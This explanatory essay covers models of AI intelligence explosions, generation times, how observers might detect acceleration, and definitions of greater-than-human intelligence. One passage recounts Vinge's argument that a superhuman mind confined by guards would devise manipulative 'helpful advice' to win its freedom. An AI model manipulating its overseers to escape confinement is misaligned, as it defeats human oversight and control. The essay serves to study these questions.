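The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists commonly use:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the ability of AI systems, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much a more able system speeds up further progress.

| r | Effect of doubling A on the speed of progress | Growth of A over time |
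|---|---|---|
| −1 | halves it | with the square root of time |
| 0 | none | in a straight line |
| 1/2 | multiplies it by 1.4 | with the square of time |
| 1 | doubles it | exponential |
| 2 | quadruples it | hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |

Feedback alone is therefore not enough for an explosion. When r is 1/2, better systems do speed up research, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling. When r is exactly 1, that rate stays constant. Any value above 1 makes it rise with A, and A then reaches infinity after a time of

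t* = 1/((r − 1)g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. If A begins by growing at 5% a year and r is 2, this gives 20 years. If r is 1.1, it gives 200 years. The date is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1, and at r = 1 there is no date at all.

### The version for AI research

Chan and colleagues use a more detailed equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, researchers partly hinder one another. The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

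With a fixed number of researchers, β slows everything down. If it equals 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the last. Automation changes this because better software also means more researchers. Once AI systems do all the research, a doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

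dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. This is the simple feedback equation again, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty.

Chan and colleagues express the same condition as a ratio, λ/β, which they call the "returns to research effort" and, confusingly, also write as r. The ratio and the exponent are different numbers, but one is above 1 exactly when the other is.

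They estimated λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01 by averaging results that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had obtained from historical data on three subfields of AI. Li and colleagues use the same figures, which give a ratio of 1.386 and an exponent of 1.39. The ratio and exponent are so similar only because β is close to 1.

These estimates are very uncertain. The central values of the ratio in the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would fade instead of accelerating.

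The estimate for λ is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though people working at the same time usually duplicate some of one another's work. Ord's version of the equation limits λ to 1 for that reason. If λ is really 1 and β is 1.01, the exponent is 0.99 and no explosion follows. If both estimates are too high but their ratio of 1.386 is right, a λ of 1 goes with a β of 0.72, so the exponent is 1.28 and an explosion still follows.

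Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew quickly during the same years as the research workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. This likely source of error would make the ratio too high. Other omissions could make it too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and a brilliant researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones cannot.

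### From a doubling time to a date

Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months as the time in which better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training, which is a growth rate of about 15.4% a month. Using the formula for t* with an exponent of 1.39, Li and colleagues calculated that software quality would become infinite after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.65 months.

Chan and colleagues calculated that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The first calculation has progress becoming infinite before then because the two calculations use "a doubling time of 4.5 months" differently. In the first, it describes the growth rate at the starting moment. Growth speeds up from there, so the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. In the second, the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, and progress would become infinite at 19 months.

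The table follows the second meaning. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Software quality, compared with the start | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 10.6 | 8 | 2 months |
| 6 | 15.2 | 64 | 27 days |
| 9 | 17.3 | 512 | 12 days |
| 20 | 18.9 | 1 million | 15 hours |
| 30 | 19.0 | 1 billion | 1 hour |

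The last rows are absurd as forecasts, since a large training run can currently take three months or more. Chan and colleagues read the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. They argue that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can run only so fast. They also expect λ/β to fall below 1 eventually because of physical limits. Economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year, so even the middle rows go far beyond the evidence. Li and colleagues likewise present their dates as illustrations.

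Even if the model's assumptions held for only a year and a half, things could change quickly. By the ninth doubling, without anything becoming infinite, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

### What is growing?

Good wrote about machines that become more intelligent, but in most of these models A doesn't measure intelligence. When A stands for efficiency, a higher A lets a company run more AI researchers on its chips, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he thinks nobody using this approach has yet modelled an intelligence explosion.

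A company might go from a million artificial researchers of human ability to a billion, and make very fast progress as a result, without creating a single mind greater than a human one, as the threshold definition requires. But Vinge included networks and teams, which makes it unclear whether the billion together would count as such a mind.

Chan and colleagues want A to cover both efficiency and new capabilities, but they call it frustratingly unclear how to weigh them against each other. Existing estimates of λ/β measure training efficiency. The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently AI systems run once trained, and the returns to research on that kind of efficiency may be different.

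The equation also leaves out computing power, which researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, but its two models gave conflicting results. According to Chan and colleagues, this evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow.

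Nobody knows whether small experiments can show which improvements will work in a huge model. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but this may not be possible for most improvements. If it isn't, a billion artificial researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips to run large experiments on.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the simple feedback equation, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in infinity. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation, not from feedback as such. He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function f(A):

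dA/dt = f(A)

If ability A grows at a rate f(A), gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over every level above the starting point gives the time A needs to reach infinity. If the total is finite, the curve has a finite-time singularity. If the total is infinite, A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows.

Ord's example of the second case is

dA/dt = A log A

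The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is faster than exponential but too slow to produce a singularity. The solution is the double exponential A = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

Such an equation could describe a research community. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another. Multiplying the number of researchers by each one's contribution gives A log A. Kurzweil preferred this equation in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

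Ord accepts that few functions behave this way. Raising A to the power 1.001 restores the singularity, and a little duplication of effort could slow growth to less than exponential. Still, the example shows why rising growth rates do not prove that infinity is approaching. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, many economists' models would suggest a hyperbola. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in the first year but never become infinite.

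### Generation time

A more serious obstacle to a singularity is that each round of improvement takes time. The equations above assume that a gain in ability speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the "generation time".

Whether AI systems improve continuously or in rounds makes a large difference, even when everything else is the same. Suppose they start at a level of 1 and add the square of their current level in each three-month round. Over fifteen months, they go from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If the same feedback worked continuously, their level would reach infinity after three months. With rounds of a fixed length, it never reaches infinity, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

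Ord proves that a singularity requires two things:

- The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains must add up to infinity, though each round may add less than the last.

Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if ability grows astronomically in every round. If round n instead lasts 1/n^1.01, the total is finite, about 100.6 units of time, and even tiny gains can produce a singularity. Yudkowsky's halving times shrink more than fast enough to give a finite total.

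The two series are almost impossible to tell apart in practice. After a million rounds, the first has taken about 14.4 units of time and the second about 13.5. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless researchers already know the form of the equation, though he thinks rising returns would be some evidence for one.

A shrinking doubling time is not enough to show that self-improvement counts as an explosion. If each round of improvement takes three months but multiplies ability by 2, then by 4, then by 16, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time, the length of each round, stays at three months. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

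The generation time depends on what the AI systems are improving. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought distinguish three cases. In a software explosion, AI systems improve algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. In an AI-technology explosion, they also improve chip design and the technology for making chips. In a full-stack explosion, they also increase the number of chips by building factories, power stations and whatever else production requires.

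Software has by far the shortest rounds of improvement, because developers can put an improved system to work almost immediately. Ord's range runs from seconds for changes to the program that runs around a model to months for a better method of initial training. A replacement for today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Although hardware loops are slower, improving hardware along with software increases more of the inputs to research, so the returns can be stronger and the feedback is less likely to fade.

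The main dispute is over how short the rounds can get. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past. AI systems might therefore keep shortening them. Ord agrees that they could get much shorter but thinks it highly unlikely that their length could get arbitrarily close to zero. He seems right, since even a very efficient experiment takes some time to run.

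If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time and multiplies ability by the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to have several phases. Growth is exponential at first, while human researchers drive it. It becomes faster than exponential as AI systems take over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. It finally levels off at some limit of hardware, algorithms or data.

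The second exponential could still be extremely fast. If ability doubled every round and the shortest possible round took a day, ability would grow about a billionfold in a month. The lack of a singularity therefore shouldn't much reassure anyone worried about control. Ord makes a similar point about a much milder case, in which AI research runs ten times as fast but the shape of the curve doesn't change. Society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

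Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model. They assumed that an idea increases the research workforce only after a fixed deployment delay and proved that any such delay prevents a singularity, however high λ/β is. During each delay, the size of the workforce depends only on ideas from before the delay began, so the workforce can make only a finite amount of progress.

With a delay of three months and a ratio of 1.386, the logarithm of A would eventually double about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had already improved a thousandfold would reach a total improvement of a millionfold 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold 6.4 months after that. The proof covers only systems in which all the feedback passes through the delay. If some improvements took effect immediately, a singularity might be possible again.

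### How soon could an observer detect acceleration?

Li and colleagues also replaced the basic model's smooth curve with random steps. In their version, which has no deployment delay, ideas arrive at random times and each multiplies software quality by some factor. The better the software, the sooner the next idea tends to arrive. The randomness does not change whether there is a singularity, but the model now gives a range of possible dates instead of a single date.

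They then imagined an observer who sees every idea arrive and must decide whether ideas are coming at a constant average rate or a rising one, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The observer already knows the starting rate and how much each idea would speed up the next if progress were accelerating.

| Improvement from each idea | Average date of the singularity (months) | Range containing 90% of dates (months) | Ideas needed for the test | Average time left after the test (months) |
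|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

An observer needs to see fewer ideas when each one is large, but large ideas take longer to arrive, and the warning comes much later than it would with many small ones. If every idea doubles the quality of the software, the observer needs to see nine. By then, progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start, and less than two months remain on average.

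Small ideas put an observer at a disadvantage because each changes the pace very little. Li and colleagues proved that the number of observations needed is proportional to the two-thirds power of the inverse of the speedup per idea. If each idea speeds up the next by only an eighth as much, the observer needs about four times as many ideas.

Real observers would do worse because they see papers, experiments and new models rather than a clean sequence of ideas of equal size. Li and colleagues think observers who did not know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many observations, but have not proved it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations would guarantee a reliable answer.

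Uncertainty about λ/β affects the date even more than randomness does. Li and colleagues used an illustrative range of values, based on one of the wide intervals above, which gave a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. In those cases, the median time to a singularity was 17.3 months, but there was a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average time was infinite because a ratio barely above 1 leads to an extremely long wait.

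### The choice of scale

Any claim that intelligence is growing exponentially, or faster, also depends on how people assign numbers to it. Two researchers can rank all systems in the same order of intelligence and still disagree about whether one is twice as intelligent as another or 1% more intelligent.

As with Elo ratings in chess, a logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line, and it turns a double exponential into an ordinary exponential. For the same machines, a researcher who measured A would then report faster-than-exponential growth, while one who measured the logarithm of A would not.

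Taking the logarithm of A does not remove a singularity, because the logarithm goes to infinity whenever A does. A score with a maximum can remove it. Suppose A follows the hyperbola 20/(20 − t), where t is in years, so that A becomes infinite after 20 years. If a third researcher uses the score 1 − 1/A, the score equals t/20, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over those 20 years.

| How A grows | Logarithm of A | 1 − 1/A |
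|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | straight line | approaches 1 but never reaches it |
| As a double exponential | exponential | approaches 1 but never reaches it |
| As 20/(20 − t) | infinite after 20 years | straight line that reaches 1 after 20 years |

Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. He concludes that switching between similar measures never changes whether or when there is a singularity, but can change whether growth is faster than exponential. A researcher looking for a singularity can therefore use either a measure or its logarithm, but the choice between a measure with a maximum and one without still matters.

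Ord's example is a machine that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The average time between its failures might go to infinity at a certain date, but this would only mean that its reliability reaches 100%, which is possible for a particular kind of task. He compares this to the event horizon of a black hole, where an early description had an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

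He applies the point to the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, however long they were. The system might still learn slowly, lack creativity or fail at other kinds of work, so it would not necessarily be as intelligent as a human.

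Hutter had described the same problem in 2012, using an imagined chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play. There is no explosion on this scale, but the same progress goes to infinity when measured by 1/(1 − I). Hutter thought the original scale more plausible for chess, because a program that moves from 0.5 to 0.501 is only slightly better. But he noted that a tiny advantage can decide who wins, as a split second does in a race, so small gains near the maximum might still have large effects.

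### Would anyone notice?

Hutter asked whether the participants in an explosion would notice it. He imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world on a computer. If the computer gets faster, and the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no change, because their clocks, conversations and scientific discoveries keep the same pace relative to one another. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down. If the computer's speed went to infinity at a finite date, the inhabitants could live through an endless future before that date, while the outside world seemed to stop.

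People outside would see the virtual world speed up. At first they could record its events and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow. Hutter argued that a very advanced society might look like random noise from outside, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. He asked whether an intelligence explosion would really have happened if neither the people inside nor those outside experienced one.

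Hutter's example shows that faster computing is not the same as greater intelligence. The inhabitants may think no better than before, which makes them at most a case of Vinge's weak superhumanity. Speeding up only the inhabitants, however, would give them more time to think about each observation. Their decisions should then improve, although Hutter suspected a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

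AI research is closer to this second case, because factories and laboratories would not speed up as much as the researchers. As artificial researchers became faster, each delivery of new chips would seem to them to take longer than the last.

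## What counts as greater-than-human intelligence?

The threshold definition works only if people can tell whether a given mind is more intelligent than humans. The milder of critics' two objections to this comparison is that "greater-than-human" has borderline cases, like the word "adult". People may disagree about whether a seventeen-year-old is an adult, but the word is still useful because other cases, such as a forty-year-old or a six-year-old, are clear.

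The more serious objection is that "greater-than-human intelligence" is undefined, so a comparison has no answer until someone chooses a measure. Similarly, Canada is larger than Nigeria by area but smaller by population, so which is larger overall depends on the measure. Some comparisons are still safe, since China is larger than Luxembourg by either measure.

"Greater-than-human intelligence" leaves open which humans to compare a mind with, whether greater speed is enough, and which tasks count.

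### Which humans?

Good required his ultraintelligent machine to surpass "any man however clever" at every intellectual activity. This is a higher standard than beating the cleverest person alive, because even a genius loses to specialists in most fields. The machine has to beat the best mathematicians at mathematics and the best novelists at writing novels.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind ranked AI systems by the share of skilled adults each outperforms, from at least half for "competent" to everyone for "superhuman". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with roughly the range of abilities a person has. This is a lower standard than Vinge's threshold, because a machine that only matched people would meet it.

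Requiring a machine to surpass the most intelligent person rather than an average one can delay the date a little or a lot. On the invented scale used earlier with Sandberg's "linear takeover" model, a machine passes the average person after 45 years and the most intelligent after 47.5. The gap was much longer in chess, where the program Mac Hack beat a human tournament player in 1967 but no computer beat the world champion in a match until thirty years later.

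Comparing a machine with a team also requires deciding how many copies of the machine to include. Suppose 500 engineers can design a better engine than one machine can, but their salaries would pay for 10,000 copies of the machine. At equal cost, the machines may well design the better engine. A comparison with all of humanity is the hardest to win, since the machine would have to outdo every university, company and laboratory at once.

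### Does speed count?

Vinge introduced the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster, while arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. He argued that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that would also lead to freedom. Three of those years would last about a minute and a half for the guards.

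"Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to describe precisely, and gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight, but thought the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Walsh adapted the example to argue that faster chips do not make machines more intelligent, since a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess.

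The example is convincing about dogs but shows less about fast human minds. A dog cannot do physics at any speed, but a physicist who could fit a thousand years of thought into a week would probably outdo every rival at theoretical work. Vinge counted weak superhumanity as a kind of superhumanity. In 1998 he wrote that people who copied their minds into faster computers would not become much greater within themselves, though they would seem superhuman to others.

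*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves by adding more minds or organising them better. The speed and quality forms correspond closely to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity, and the collective form includes his networks of computers and users.

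A collective does best when its members can divide up the work. Bostrom therefore thought a quality superintelligence might solve some problems that a collective superintelligence could not. Chess is a modest example of work that is hard to divide. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote.

The line between speed and quality is less clear. A person with enough paper and time could carry out any computation by hand, one step at a time. The discussion notes in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* raise the question of whether a quality superintelligence is therefore just a very fast one. It might be in principle, but on Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, a person doing one calculation a second would need over 300 million years to reproduce one second of a brain's work. Bostrom's distinction holds because it concerns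 what people can do in practice. Whether the person would understand the result is a separate question.

| Definition | Compared with which humans? | On which tasks? | Is speed alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Every person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Not stated |
| Weak superhumanity (Vinge) | A human-like mind | Whatever that mind can do | Yes |
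| Strong superhumanity (Vinge) | A human-like mind | Not stated | No |
| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | Humans in general | Whatever a human mind can do | Yes |
| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | Existing minds and organisations | Many very general fields | No |
| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | Humans in general | Tasks humans cannot do in practice | No |

Good did not mention speed, but speed matters in almost any task once there is a time limit. A machine that needed a century to prove a theorem would not surpass a mathematician who needed a week.

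### Which tasks, and how much does each count?

Suppose two AI systems and a person take five tests, each scored out of 100. One examiner weights the tests equally. Another cares mainly about research and gives more weight to mathematics and programming.

| Test | System A | System B | Person | Equal weights | Research weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 72 | 70 | 20% | 30% |
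| Programming | 90 | 74 | 70 | 20% | 30% |
| Writing | 80 | 78 | 72 | 20% | 20% |
| Remembering last month's work | 10 | 75 | 74 | 20% | 10% |
| Reading maps and diagrams | 40 | 76 | 74 | 20% | 10% |
| **Average with equal weights** | 63 | 75 | 72 | | |
| **Average with research weights** | 76.5 | 74.5 | 71.2 | | |

With equal weights, system A ranks last, nine points behind the person. With research weights and the same test scores, it ranks first, five points ahead of the person. Whether system A is more intelligent than the person is therefore undefined until somebody picks the weights.

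System B, by contrast, beats the person on every test, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights. Good's definition also requires a win on every task and so needs no weights, but it is far harder to meet. System B would fail it, because many mathematicians are better than this particular person. Long lists of tasks make it harder still. If a machine had a 95% chance of winning each of 100 independent contests, its chance of winning all of them would be about 0.6%. Good also required the machine to win by a wide margin.

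Taken literally, "all the intellectual activities" is an impossible standard. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment a computer could simulate and better in at least one. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards the choice that agent would make and punishes every other choice. An everyday version is a quiz that counts an answer as correct only if it matches what a particular six-year-old wrote. The child gets full marks, and a superintelligence would have to guess the child's answers to do as well.

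The list of tasks therefore has to be limited to things people care about. Bostrom's general definition, which *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* quotes, requires a superintelligence to outperform humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This excludes the six-year-old's quiz and allows a few failures. "Virtually all" and "of interest" leave borderline cases unclear, but they make the standard possible to meet.

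### A universal measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a machine.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
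- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment in a set called E, which contains all those that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

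One of their examples of an environment is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If somebody has tampered with the coins, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets the weights. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter based this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

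Other researchers have questioned these weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, even though almost all environments take more.

The measure rewards generality. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, would score very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. They do not know how high a human would score, and suggest that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Without a human score, the formula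 does not provide a threshold for greater-than-human intelligence.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that do. But a number can be well defined even if nobody can compute it, so this problem alone does not make universal intelligence undefined.

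The choice of reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs, is a more serious problem because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. This change is small for a long program, but a difference of 20 bits can make an environment count a million times more or less.

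Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine gives most of the weight to a world in which any departure from the agent's usual behaviour means zero reward forever. They called the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective". They considered such reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for identifying a natural one. The objection that intelligence is undefined therefore applies precisely to this measure, because the ranking depends on which reference machine is chosen and the theory does not specify one.

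### A test based on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach, defining AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. They score an AI on ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistics on human intelligence tests.

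| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Repeat nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
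| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total depends heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, it would score 97%. If long-term memory storage made up half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest, it would score 32%. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however high its other scores are. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system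 with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the separate scores with the total.

The test is also limited for the threshold definition because its scale stops at the human level. A system gets the maximum 10 for mathematics whether it matches a good student or surpasses every mathematician. Even a score of 100% represents one highly proficient person, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people. The test can show that a machine still lacks some human ability, but not how far it exceeds humans in others.

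In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page. Results on other tests suggest that the 2025 scores are badly out of date. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The same model produced both scores, so examiners must also decide whether they are testing a model alone or with its supporting software.

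### Uneven abilities and a single crossing

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the abilities of current AI systems as "jagged". Machines that are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others do not pass the human level at a single moment. Suppose a series of machines overtakes people at five tasks after 1, 5, 6, 7 and 30 years. The crossing happens in year 6 if it requires a majority of the tasks, and in year 30 if it requires all of them.

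By year 30, the machines would have been improving at the other four tasks for decades. The first machine to match people at everything would therefore be far better than them at most things. With abilities this uneven, a machine of roughly human ability at every task might never exist, though Vinge expected one to come shortly before a superhuman machine.

The required reliability also matters. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. An examiner could therefore place the same system above or below a human professional by changing the required success rate.

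If the weak spots eventually disappear, uneven progress would still leave a clear before and after, separated by a long period when people could reasonably disagree about whether machines had surpassed human intelligence. But if machines stayed weak at some important task, the disagreement would be permanent, because they would never meet Good's standard but would long since have passed the human level on some weighted averages.

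### Is there one thing to compare?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He pointed out that a squirrel can remember the locations of thousands of acorns for years, which no human can do.

Kelly is right about cases like system A, where the answer depends on how much weight each ability gets. But his squirrel example shows that his conclusion goes too far. If a mind had to win at every task to count as more intelligent, humans would not be more intelligent than squirrels. Hardly anyone doubts that humans are more intelligent, because people agree well enough on which abilities matter and humans are ahead on nearly all of them. A machine with a similar lead over humans would be more intelligent in the same sense.

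Another reply is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number can describe their abilities fairly well. Psychologists call the factor common to these tests *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work. However, this pattern may not hold for machines. GPT-5 got full marks in calculus but could not remember the previous day, a combination that is very rare in people. Kelly's objection therefore supports the charge that the threshold is undefined for machines with very uneven abilities, but not for machines that are ahead of people in almost every ability.

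François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, objected to the idea of general intelligence in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), arguing that every intelligence is specialised for certain problems, and the human mind for human life. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, accounting for what it already knew and how much practice it had.

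Good's and Chollet's definitions can give different results. If one player reaches a certain level at chess after a hundred games and another needs ten million to reach the same level, Chollet would call the first player more intelligent. Good's definition concerns what a machine can do, so it would treat them as equals. This supports the charge that the threshold is undefined, since "intelligence" can mean either ability or efficiency of learning. Choosing one meaning would remove this ambiguity, and machines can compete on both. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. That comparison leaves out the model's enormous amount of training before it saw the games, which Chollet's definition would take into account.

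### The human level and the firms above it

Walsh doubted that the human level was a tipping point for self-improvement, and his reasons also count against using it as a threshold. He wrote that human intelligence is one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, or more accurately a spread of points, because people differ in intelligence. He added that Copernicus and Darwin had already shown humans to be less special than they believed.

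People vary in intelligence, which supports the charge that the threshold is vague at the edges. But an arbitrary threshold can still be well defined. A flood behaves the same way when it reaches a doorstep, but the doorstep's height is easy to measure and matters a great deal to the people inside. The human level matters in a similar way, because if something exceeded it, people would no longer be the best available thinkers. Walsh's objection is much stronger against the claim that self-improvement must take off at that point.

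In 1998 Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets are already superhuman, which raises the question of what counts as a mind. His examples included the organisation that put people on the Moon and the war economies of the 1940s, which people assembled for a purpose and later took apart. He accepted that a company has no superhuman consciousness, but argued that its chief executive makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of earlier work by others.

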